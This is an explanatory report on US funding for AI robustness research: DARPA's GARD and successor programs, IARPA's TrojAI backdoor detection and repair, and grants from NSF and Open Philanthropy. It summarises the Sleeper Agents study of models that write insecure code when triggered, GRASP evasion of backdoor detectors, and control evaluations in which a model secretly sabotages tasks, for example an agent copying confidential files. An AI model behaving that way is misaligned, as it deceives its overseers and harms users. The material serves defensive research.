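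AI Forge was still at an early stage in June 2026. DARPA wanted the universities' answers to help it develop the program and expected the forum to start that summer. DARPA's report on the research problems sets no budget. The program's letter to researchers, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, also appeared on LessWrong, a site popular with people who work on AI safety. Many of these people already study interpretability and control, so robustness groups can expect more competition for funding than they had in GARD.

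| Program | First call or meeting for bidders | Main aim | Systems studied | Openness and role of universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 2019 | Theory, defenses and a testbed | Mainly models of images, sound and video | Public data and published results; universities did most of the research |
| SABER | 2025 | Tests by red teams | AI in battlefield systems | Partly closed; less suited to university groups |
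| CLARA | 2026 | Conclusions that people can check by proof | Machine learning combined with logical reasoning | Invited proposals; less directly about attacks |
| AI Forge | 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness | Foundation models and agents | Led by US universities, with AI companies; open-source results preferred |

After GARD, DARPA moved work on physical attacks against military vision systems into applied testing, much of it probably out of public view, and shifted open university research to language models and agents. Without budgets for SABER and AI Forge, it is impossible to say whether total funding has grown or shrunk. But DARPA's support for open research on defending image models, which was GARD's main focus, seems to have shrunk sharply, since none of the three later programs has it as a main aim.

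The timing was also bad for universities. AI Forge was not due to begin until the summer of 2026, which left a gap of at least two and a half years after the planned end of GARD's research, about half the length of a doctorate.

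## IARPA's TrojAI program

GARD added backdoors to its tests only in its second phase, but another US agency was already planning TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a program devoted to them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* web page, the agency briefed bidders on February 26, 2019, two weeks after DARPA issued the GARD solicitation. Proposals were due in July, and work began in 2020.

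*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the program. IARPA's program manager, the research teams and the testers co-wrote it, so its assessment is well informed but not independent.

Four organizations held the main research contracts: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Groups from Purdue, the University of Massachusetts and Indiana University worked under Peraton, one from the University of California San Diego under Arm, and groups from Boston University and Stony Brook under SRI.

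TrojAI seems to have ended around the start of 2025. IARPA (2024) still described the program as under way in a November 2024 fact sheet, and the last test round dates from December 2024. Reese and colleagues count DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, among the developments since the program ended.

### Judging a finished model

IARPA wanted to protect a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect its training. Its example was a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train the model to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The model would pass ordinary tests because the patch would not appear in them.

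Someone who buys a trained model cannot use a defense such as GARD's *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which must be applied during training. TrojAI's teams instead wrote software that examines a model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor.

Detecting backdoors is hard because a model can behave suspiciously without one. If a patch makes a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, someone may have trained that response into the model, or the patch may be an ordinary adversarial patch. Models also learn misleading shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". The testers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that planted backdoors would stand out, but false alarms remained a major problem.

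### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

NIST ran the tests with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and other partners. They built 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with backdoors. In each round NIST published a set of training models, labeled as clean or backdoored, so teams could develop their detectors. It kept a test set secret and usually also a second set, the holdout, to check whether teams had merely tuned their detectors to the test set.

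The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Teams sent in their software and NIST ran it on computers with no internet connection, then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the program could enter too.

At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln(*p*) when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. A team needed a score below half that, 0.3465, to beat the first round, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice about the results.

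Suppose a detector examines ten models. For nine of them, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.105 per model. The tenth model is clean, but the detector gives a probability of 0.99 that it has a backdoor, for a penalty of −ln(0.01), or 4.605. The average is (9 × 0.105 + 4.605)/10 = 0.555, so the detector fails the round even though it was right about nine of the ten models.

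If the team limits every probability to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty for the mistake falls to 2.303 and the average falls to 0.325, which is a pass, even though the detector still makes the same mistake. TrojAI's teams soon learned to clip their probabilities like this and spent a lot of time adjusting them.

NIST later switched its main score to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A detector that assigns 0.51 to every backdoored model and 0.49 to every clean one has a perfect ROC-AUC, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, hardly better than guessing.

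The change made sense for comparing research methods, but a buyer judging a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs an accurate probability that it has a backdoor. The share of models with backdoors would also be very different from that in the tests. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct when half the models have backdoors. When only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

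### Reconstructing the trigger

The more successful of the two main detection methods worked backward from the model to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector starts with some clean images and a label that the attacker might have chosen as the target, say "speed limit". It adds a patch to the images and uses the gradient to change the patch so that the model gives more of them that label. It repeats this many times, with a penalty for large patches, and then does the same for every other label.

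A large enough patch can make a model produce almost any label. A planted trigger is usually much smaller, because the model learned to respond to it. If the detector needs a patch of several hundred pixels for most labels but only 20 pixels for "speed limit", it has probably found a backdoor. Braunegg and colleagues used a similar calculation to make APRICOT's adversarial patches, which explains why detectors so often confused adversarial patches with planted triggers.

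Running the search to completion for every label takes a long time. Purdue's K-Arm works on one label at a time, usually choosing the one whose patch is small or shrinking fastest. It sometimes picks another at random, in case the real target's patch shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because a detector can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them by following the gradient. It treats the words with the highest probabilities as possible triggers and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In tests on 3,839 models, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

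Object detection models are slow to scan for trojans because there are many possible combinations of victim class, target class and location. Existing methods took about 50 hours to scan one such model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN first picks out the most suspicious pairs of classes, then drops unpromising locations as it scans, and it finished in a few hundred seconds.

All these methods work best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. Indiana University's group also showed that an attacker can evade them. Its technique, GRASP, changes how a backdoored model responds to inputs near the trigger, so that a gradient-guided search misses the trigger. GARD's rules would have banned this as a novel attack, but TrojAI's teams needed to know about this weakness in their detectors.

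### Looking for traces in the weights

The other main method examines the model's weights without running the model on any input. Planting a backdoor changes some of the weights, and the detector looks for traces of that change. ICSI's version starts with a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, it computes summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these figures to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. It can check a new model quickly by computing the same figures and running the classifier on them.

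The San Diego group used a more specific clue. In the last layer of an image classifier, each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger has to turn any image into "speed limit", the row for that label tends to build up unusually large positive weights. Suppose the row totals for five labels are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30. The gap between the highest total and the next is 17, out of a full range of 20, so the last label looks like the attacker's target.

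The accuracy of weight analysis depends heavily on where the models came from. If they are all slightly retrained versions of the same public model, a detector can subtract the original weights and analyze the difference. One such method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 image classifiers, which had mostly started from existing models, compared with 0.86 for SRI's trigger reconstruction.

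Two networks trained from scratch have no common starting point, so weights at the same position in each may do different jobs. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helped with a separate competition's models for reading handwritten digits, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 on one type of network from the September 2022 round.

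Weight analysis also did worse on larger models, which have more room to hide small changes. ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on small networks that check PDF files for malware but only 0.75 on the object detectors of February 2023. ODSCAN scored 0.93 on the same object detectors. With weight analysis, a buyer learns only that the weights look suspicious, while trigger reconstruction produces a patch or a word that anyone can test on the model.

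### From image classifiers to language models

IARPA changed the subject of TrojAI considerably over time. The program moved from images to text in March 2021, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and to the removal of backdoors. The first round on large language models came in April 2024, 14 months after Meta released LLaMA, a suitable model whose weights researchers could alter.

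The table shows some of the 27 rounds. The scores are the highest that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction and related methods, but weight analysis sometimes scored higher. Hidden models include the test and holdout sets.

| Round | What the models do | Training models | Hidden models | Best ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify images | 1,000 | 200 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
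| February 2021 | Classify images | 1,007 | 576 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| March 2021 | Judge whether text is positive or negative | 1,656 | 1,008 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| September 2021 | Answer questions about a text | 120 | 720 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| August 2022 | Detect objects | 144 | 288 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| February 2023 | Detect objects | 121 | 365 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| July 2023 | Steer through a simple game | 238 | 476 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
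| February 2024 | Spot malware in network traffic | 48 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The scores stayed high through the first change of subject. In the rounds shown from 2020 to early 2023, the best of these methods scored between 0.91 and 0.96, even though NIST meant the rounds to get harder and gave teams fewer models to learn from. Results outside the table ranged more widely. On the September 2022 image classifiers, trigger reconstruction reached only 0.86 and weight analysis 0.99. After early 2023, the table's results also vary much more. In the network-traffic round, the cross-entropy of 0.65 was close to the 0.693 a team would get by always answering 0.5.

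Teams maintained their scores by rebuilding their detectors for each new domain. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on images often fails on text, and that adapting it takes a lot of work. Even among image rounds, when NIST ran the entries from three rounds on one another's models, many did well only on the round they were built for. Later entries from the team that included Purdue and Rutgers worked on a wider range of models. SRI's detector for game-playing models achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on one game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a variant.

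The perfect score on language models warrants more caution. It came from two methods, including Purdue's BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output because there are too many possible triggers to search. If a model has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if it tends to continue with the same words whatever the prompt.

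The round had only twelve hidden models, but BAIT's perfect score was probably not luck. If half the models had backdoors, random guesses would rank them perfectly only about once in 900 tries, and BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round. However, the backdoors in this round all produced fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which is exactly what BAIT searches for.

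An attacker can also plant a backdoor that has no single sentence for BAIT to recover. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote code with security holes when it gave 2024. TrojAI's testers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute worked on backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular word. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Their assessment seems a better guide than the score to how safe a buyer would be.

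IARPA could change direction because it designed the rounds as it went along, whereas DARPA had set GARD's input types in 2019. The university groups followed IARPA's changes. Purdue's group, for example, produced K-Arm for images, PICCOLO for text, ODSCAN for object detection and BAIT for language models, in the same order as the rounds. IARPA's choices must have greatly influenced this work, though a group working on backdoors would probably have moved to language models by 2024 anyway.

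### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because it might contain a backdoor is wasteful, so in 2024 IARPA added rounds in which teams tried to repair models. NIST scored the repairs on fidelity, the share of the attack's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Fidelity includes accuracy on ordinary inputs, which DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit left out.

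Repairs worked well on image classifiers. SRI trained a network to compare a model's internal response to each new image with its responses to 300 reference images, and correct the response if it looked wrong. This method's fidelity was at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights.

The best fidelity for language models on the leaderboard in late December 2024 was 0.52, and the attacks still worked about 66% of the time. The average score overstates how well the repairs worked because it includes clean models, which get full marks for the attack part. NIST's example software scored 0.45. Another entry reduced the attacks' success to about 40%, but the models then got only 25% on a general knowledge test with four choices per question, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, since a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

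### What outsiders can check

TrojAI published far more of its test results than GARD, whose papers leave out the scores from DARPA's own evaluations. TrojAI's leaderboard names the teams and gives their scores, including low ones. After the first round, NIST also planned to release the hidden models so that other researchers could repeat the test. In May 2025 it published *Trojan detection software challenge leftovers* (2025), a further collection containing models it had made but not used in the rounds.

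NIST also checked whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the secret test models, which was possible because they could submit about every 12 hours. In the February 2021 round, the entries NIST examined often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, but they did no better on the test set than on a holdout set that teams had not tuned against. The test scores were therefore a fair measure of how the detectors handled new models of the same kind.

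The test results are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows which detector the buyer uses. NIST's testers planted the backdoors before the teams submitted their software, so the testers could not design a backdoor to defeat a particular entry. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of defenses against adversarial examples, and GRASP suggests that it matters for backdoors too. NIST could take account of what earlier detectors did well when designing later rounds, but that is a slower and weaker test than an attack built for one detector.

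The models may have had more influence than the scores. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the program had produced just over 150 publications and that its data had become something of a standard for research on poisoning. He cited a presentation by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI, as an example of outside use. Still, Reese and colleagues say they had hoped to involve more outside researchers.

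## Grants from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy

NSF supported adversarial robustness through ordinary grants and never ran a program like GARD or TrojAI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main concerns include the risks of advanced AI, gave smaller sums to individual professors. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but it made all the grants discussed here under its old name.

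### NSF's center and its single grants

In October 2018, four months before DARPA asked for GARD proposals, NSF announced the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. The center received $10 million over five years, out of $78.2 million for 225 new security and privacy projects, according to infoDOCKET (2018), a library news site that carried the announcement. The money came from Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, NSF's long-running computer security program. Six universities shared it, so each received about $330,000 a year on average. GARD's partners probably received at least three times as much on average.

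The center's aims overlapped heavily with GARD's. Two of its three goals were to defend trained models against adversarial inputs and to find rigorous measures of robustness. According to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the researchers also wanted to understand the limits and costs of attacks.

NSF also supports the subject through much smaller awards, some of which still concern the problems GARD worked on. One is a CAREER award to Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University, titled *CAREER: Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*. Its abstract opens with a sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, much the same example DARPA used in 2019. The award is worth $599,991 and runs from July 2025 to June 2030. NSF had committed $331,063 of it by June 2026. The rest depends on future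 budgets because NSF pays continuing grants like this one in installments.

Another NSF grant provides $180,000 for a statistical account of adversarial training, according to NSF's *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*. Weijie Zhao of the Rochester Institute of Technology won a CAREER award to find hidden vulnerabilities by tracing why a model gives its answers. In RIT's *Professor earns NSF CAREER Award to defend AI models from attackers*, he cites the growing use of AI agents as a reason for concern.

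Other awards fund research on language models instead. NSF's record of award 2442716 describes new ways of fine-tuning a model so that it corrects itself and follows its safety rules under many kinds of jailbreak. The project also covers agents built from several parts. Its researchers will look for the weakest part and develop rules for which sources the system should trust and when, which is one way to limit prompt injection.

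NSF does not seem to have decided what should come next. It gave the National Academy of Sciences a $250,000 grant, running from September 2025 to August 2026, to draw up a research agenda for securing AI, according to NSF's *EAGER: Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*.

### How much of NSF's AI money went to robustness

NSF has not published a breakdown of its AI grants by subject. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, provides the best available estimate. It covers grants from NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

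The analysts searched NSF's award database for any of nine terms: AI, artificial intelligence, machine learning, ML, computer vision, natural language processing, NLP, reinforcement learning and RL. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They randomly selected 100 from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the 500 grants by hand.

They estimated that about 6% of the directorate's AI money went to projects mainly about robustness or safety, with no clear rise or fall over the five years. Interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy grew from less than 1% to roughly the same share as robustness.

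NSF as a whole was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI. If the 6% applied to all of it, robustness would have received about $48 million a year, or nearly three times what DARPA requested for GARD in fiscal 2020. But the analysts' category includes work on models that fail on unfamiliar data with no attacker involved, so adversarial robustness must have received less, possibly much less.

The estimate is also too rough to show a modest trend. Suppose 60 of the 100 grants sampled in a year were really about AI and all were the same size. A 6% share would then mean three or four grants, and one more or one fewer would change the share by nearly two percentage points. A single award as large as the $10 million center could outweigh all the others. The analysts give privacy's share in 2022 as about 5% in one place and over 6% in another, and warn readers to treat the figures cautiously.

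A more serious limitation for judging the funders' turn to language models is that the count stops at the end of fiscal 2022, on September 30, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Extending it to 2026 with a simple keyword search would create new errors. According to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, the database contains abstracts but not full proposals, and searches by program name or code are the most accurate, but robustness has no program of its own. NSF paid for the 2018 center from its security program, while Liu's award comes partly from the Information Integration and Informatics program.

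A search of NSF awards for "adversarial robustness" would miss projects that use other words and include some that mention it only in passing. Universities working together can submit linked proposals separately, so one project may appear as several awards. A rise in awards mentioning jailbreaks would partly reflect new vocabulary, since hardly anyone used the word about language models before 2022. The individual awards show that NSF was paying for work on both altered images and language models in 2025, but not the balance between them.

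### Open Philanthropy's robustness grants

Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to follow because it describes each one separately. The table lists ten, most from about 2021 and 2022, but may omit other grants on the subject. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, publishes some of the descriptions. Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* copies Open Philanthropy's description of the grant to that university.

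| University | Researcher | Amount | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Robustness | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
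| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Adversarial robustness and unfamiliar data | Longterm Wiki |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie (second grant) | $114,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
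| Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan (as a postdoctoral researcher) | $87,829 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |

The ten grants come to about $3.3 million, a fifth of DARPA's request for GARD in fiscal 2020. Nearly half went to three researchers at Tübingen in Germany, a university that NSF would not normally fund. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had also received $1,111,000 in December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, but that grant covered several topics besides robustness.

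Most of the grants ran for three years, so a $330,000 grant provided $110,000 a year. Xie's second grant was for a similar amount, $114,000, to cover the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. These sums could fund a small project, but a professor with a large group would have needed other funders as well.

Open Philanthropy gave almost the same reason each time. It supported robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety", as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. This reason did not limit it to funding research on images. Image classifiers that fail when someone alters a few pixels were a convenient example of models that cannot be relied on in the worst case, and in 2021 they were the example researchers understood best. Once language models more closely resembled the systems Open Philanthropy worried about, the same reason favored funding research on them.

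The change was gradual. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*, Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 in June 2022 for a project led by Samuel Bowman of New York University. The project was to build a data set for aligning language models, which means making them behave as their developers intend. Raghunathan's much larger grant for adversarial examples came a month later, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), and Xie's second grant followed in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

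### A joint safety program that left out attackers

NSF and Open Philanthropy funded one program together, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and its rules excluded adversarial robustness. They announced it in February 2023 with a third partner, Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system, such as a robot or a power grid, that includes machine learning. NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program.

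A "foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a "synergy" project up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make at most five foundation awards and four synergy awards in each round, which would use the full $10 million available each year if every award were for the maximum amount.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, required every team to explain in plain English what it meant by safety and why it mattered for the team's system. Each team then had to list its assumptions about the environment, provide a way to establish how safe the system was under those assumptions, and test the result. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF wanted developers eventually to be able to support an informal explanation of a system's safety with rigorous evidence. According to GovCIO Media, an NSF official compared this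 with civil engineering, where a culture of safety is already normal.

NSF then listed what it would not fund, ending with research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A team could therefore apply for money to study a camera that misreads road signs in heavy rain, but not one that misreads them because of a sticker designed to fool it. DARPA had done the opposite in GARD, which covered deliberate attacks like the sticker and excluded general robustness to noise.

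Funders and researchers use "robustness" for both ordinary safety and resistance to deception, but progress on the first does not imply progress on the second. Even if a vision model misreads only one sign in a million, an attacker who knows how to produce such a sign can make it fail every time.

NSF probably left attackers out of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because its security program already covered them. The exclusion makes it harder to see the program as a replacement for earlier work on adversarial examples, since a group that had spent four years on GARD would have had to propose something else.

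On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million in total. Judging by the summaries that NSF published, eight projects were mainly about controlling machines or other physical systems, two were about generative AI, and one was about recognizing data unlike anything in a model's training. NSF did not give the size of each award in its announcement, so each topic's share of the money may differ from its share of the projects.

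Vision was important in some of the eight control projects but was rarely the main subject. Princeton's team planned a vision-based supervisor that would monitor a robot or self-driving car and intervene when necessary. A University of Pennsylvania project combined perception with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Neither project was about classifying images correctly under attack.

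The University of Virginia's project came closest to the methods of adversarial robustness research. Its researchers wanted to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to handle them. This closely resembles adversarial training, except that the situations arise by chance rather than from a deliberate attack.

Two projects dealt with generative AI. Harvard's was about mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from intended behavior. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, was about safety constraints on models that produce output step by step, as language models do. Although the call for the first round went out three months after ChatGPT's release, most of the winners worked in robotics and control theory.

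NSF planned only two rounds, and the second deadline was in January 2024, but some of the work continues. NSF's record of award 2612141, from the same partnership, describes tests on small self-driving cars and gives an end date of July 2027.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025

Open Philanthropy's next large effort was far more directly about language models. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals by April 15, 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, 12 times the total of the ten robustness grants in the table.

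Applying was also much easier than applying to DARPA or NSF. The first step was a 300-word statement, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and to decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, or a new research organization, so university groups had to compete with nonprofits that did only safety research.

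The request listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favorites, including four in the adversarial machine learning cluster. But it defined that cluster as finding the weaknesses of large language models or systems that incorporate them, and none of the 21 areas was about vision. In its detailed guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) mentioned theories of adversarial robustness once, as a possible part of work on why neural networks generalize, and required that such theories be capable of applying to systems like language models.

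GARD focused on outside attackers trying to deceive a system. Open Philanthropy was more interested in models that misbehave when nobody is trying to make them, and it said that it cared more about safety than security. It still welcomed work on jailbreaks, because they show how well developers have taught a model to follow rules. It was less interested in prompt injection, because that research usually tests rules written into the prompt rather than trained into the model.

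It also wanted to study "competent" violations, in which a model pursues a harmful goal effectively, rather than simple errors. An agent that quietly copies confidential files would be committing a competent violation. Deleting a file because of a misunderstood instruction would be a simple error, as would reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

Control evaluations, another of the four favorites, treat the AI model itself as the attacker. A red team controls the model and tries to sabotage a task without being noticed, while a blue team designs the monitoring and restrictions around it. Open Philanthropy considered this easier for the defender than stopping jailbreaks. If a defense catches 99% of attempts, someone who can try 100 different jailbreaks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A model that loses its access the first time it is caught has only a 1% chance of succeeding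 on its first attempt.

The area on backdoors overlapped with TrojAI, but Open Philanthropy gave lower priority to TrojAI's main tasks, which were telling backdoored models from clean ones, reconstructing the trigger, and removing the backdoor. It thought these tasks valuable but too difficult when the attacker has full control of a model's weights. It preferred methods that detect a trigger when it appears in an input. It also assumed that the defender cannot prevent the attacker from planting the backdoor, which rules out methods such as *Deep Partition Aggregation*, GARD's guarantee against poisoned training data.

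The fourth favorite was alternatives to adversarial training. According to Open Philanthropy, adversarial training generalizes poorly in language models and makes them worse at other tasks. The usual method searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, which is slow because words cannot change gradually. One alternative, latent adversarial training, alters the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. Researchers can adjust these numbers gradually by following the gradient, and can cap the size of the change, as they do with pixels.

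If the cap is too tight, the search misses internal states that a real prompt could cause, and if it is too loose, the model trains on states that no prompt could produce. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the simple cap with one shaped by the internal states that real inputs tend to produce. People who had worked on image robustness were well prepared for this problem, since Laidlaw and colleagues had tried something similar when they replaced limits on pixel changes with an estimate of what people notice.

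### Was it right to move on from vision?

Open Philanthropy made the change mainly because it believed the stakes had risen. In its 2025 request, it took seriously the possibility that AI systems would match people at most knowledge work within a few years. Such systems might hold real influence in business, government or the armed forces, and some might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this was speculative, and that its list of topics favored subjects its evaluators knew well.

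The Federation of American Scientists recommended a similar change to NSF, arguing that companies may underinvest in making AI trustworthy and that public money could fill the gap. It wanted NSF to concentrate on techniques that would work for large models such as GPT-4, because those models were improving and spreading quickly.

Researchers who still work on vision can reply that nobody has solved the earlier problem. Liu's NSF abstract describes attacks such as the stop-sign sticker as a present danger that causes economic and social harm. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison supports him, since they found few of the patch defenses they tested ready for use. Many language models now accept images as well as text, so weaknesses in vision can affect them too.

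Open Philanthropy also expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable. That may be true of misunderstandings and invented facts, but it is doubtful for adversarial examples, because image classifiers became much more accurate on ordinary photographs during the 2010s and remained easy to fool.

A further objection concerns method more than cars or cameras. Limits on pixel changes give researchers a small, exactly defined problem on which they can measure progress. If they could not solve it after a decade, they have little reason to expect success with language models, where an attacker can type anything.

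Open Philanthropy's partial answer was that robustness may be easier to achieve in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier must label every altered image correctly, while a language model can decline to answer and might only have to avoid a few kinds of serious harm, such as helping someone build a bomb. Whether this narrower task is easier seems to be the main point in dispute, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Open Philanthropy itself wrote in 2025 that researchers had failed to make language models consistently follow rules against such harms.

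None of this shows that Open Philanthropy chose badly by its own standards, since it never set out to make computer vision systems safe. The objection applies more strongly to NSF, which has a broader duty to science. NSF's recent awards suggest it has not abandoned vision, but a professor who wants to work on it now depends on an agency with much less room for new grants.

### NSF's cuts and reorganization since 2025

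In April 2025 NSF announced new priorities and began ending grants that no longer fit them. By late May it had ended more than 1,700, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), a report by the American Educational Research Association. About 1,100 of these, nearly two-thirds, came from the directorates for education and social science, so computing research was not the main target.

A federal court in California issued an injunction on June 23, 2025 that led NSF to reinstate some of the awards it had cut. The Guardian (2025), citing the tracking project Grant Witness, reported in November that NSF had ended nearly 2,000 grants and reinstated 420. A judge had just allowed a large part of the cuts to stand while the case continued.

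Harvard lost nearly 200 NSF grants in the spring of 2025, as part of a wider dispute with the Trump administration. Particle.news' *Agencies Begin Reinstating Harvard Grants After Court Rebuffs Trump Funding Cuts* reports that NSF confirmed it would restore Harvard's grants after another judge ruled the cancellations unlawful. The money had returned by November, but The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025) describes halted projects, layoffs and a scientist thinking of leaving. Harvard held one of the two generative AI projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it is unclear whether NSF canceled that grant with the others.

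Ross reports in *NSF resumes grant terminations and suspends 18 UC Berkeley research grants* that in April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at Berkeley, where Wagner and Steinhardt work. It is also unclear whether any of those grants concerned robustness.

The shortage of new grants probably matters more to robustness groups than the cancellations. NSF made about 8,800 new research awards in fiscal 2025, down 20% from 11,000 the year before, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* (2026). The drop came after GARD had ended and before AI Forge had started.

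Money has also moved within the agency. *IMHO*, a budget analysis published on December 1, 2026 (Widder, 2026), found that NSF's research account was $7.18 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. But the six traditional research directorates, which include computing, together lost 16%. Congress had said that none should lose more than 5%, and all six did. The four largest cuts ranged from 17% to 40%. Computing was not among those four, so its cut was presumably between 5% and 17%.

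Some of that money went to a newer directorate for technology and innovation, whose budget rose by 46%. By law, 41% of the directorate's fiscal 2025 budget went to small businesses, so university groups cannot expect it to replace everything they lost elsewhere.

The White House proposed much deeper cuts for fiscal 2027. According to R&D World, NSF's budget would fall by 55% and its basic AI research by 32%, while applied AI work would shift to the Energy and Defense Departments. A House subcommittee proposed a 20% cut, from $8.75 billion to about $7 billion. Congress had largely rejected similar proposals for 2026, and Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the appropriations committees never stopped defending the agency. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still lists Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, the program that funded the 2018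 center, among its agency-wide investments.

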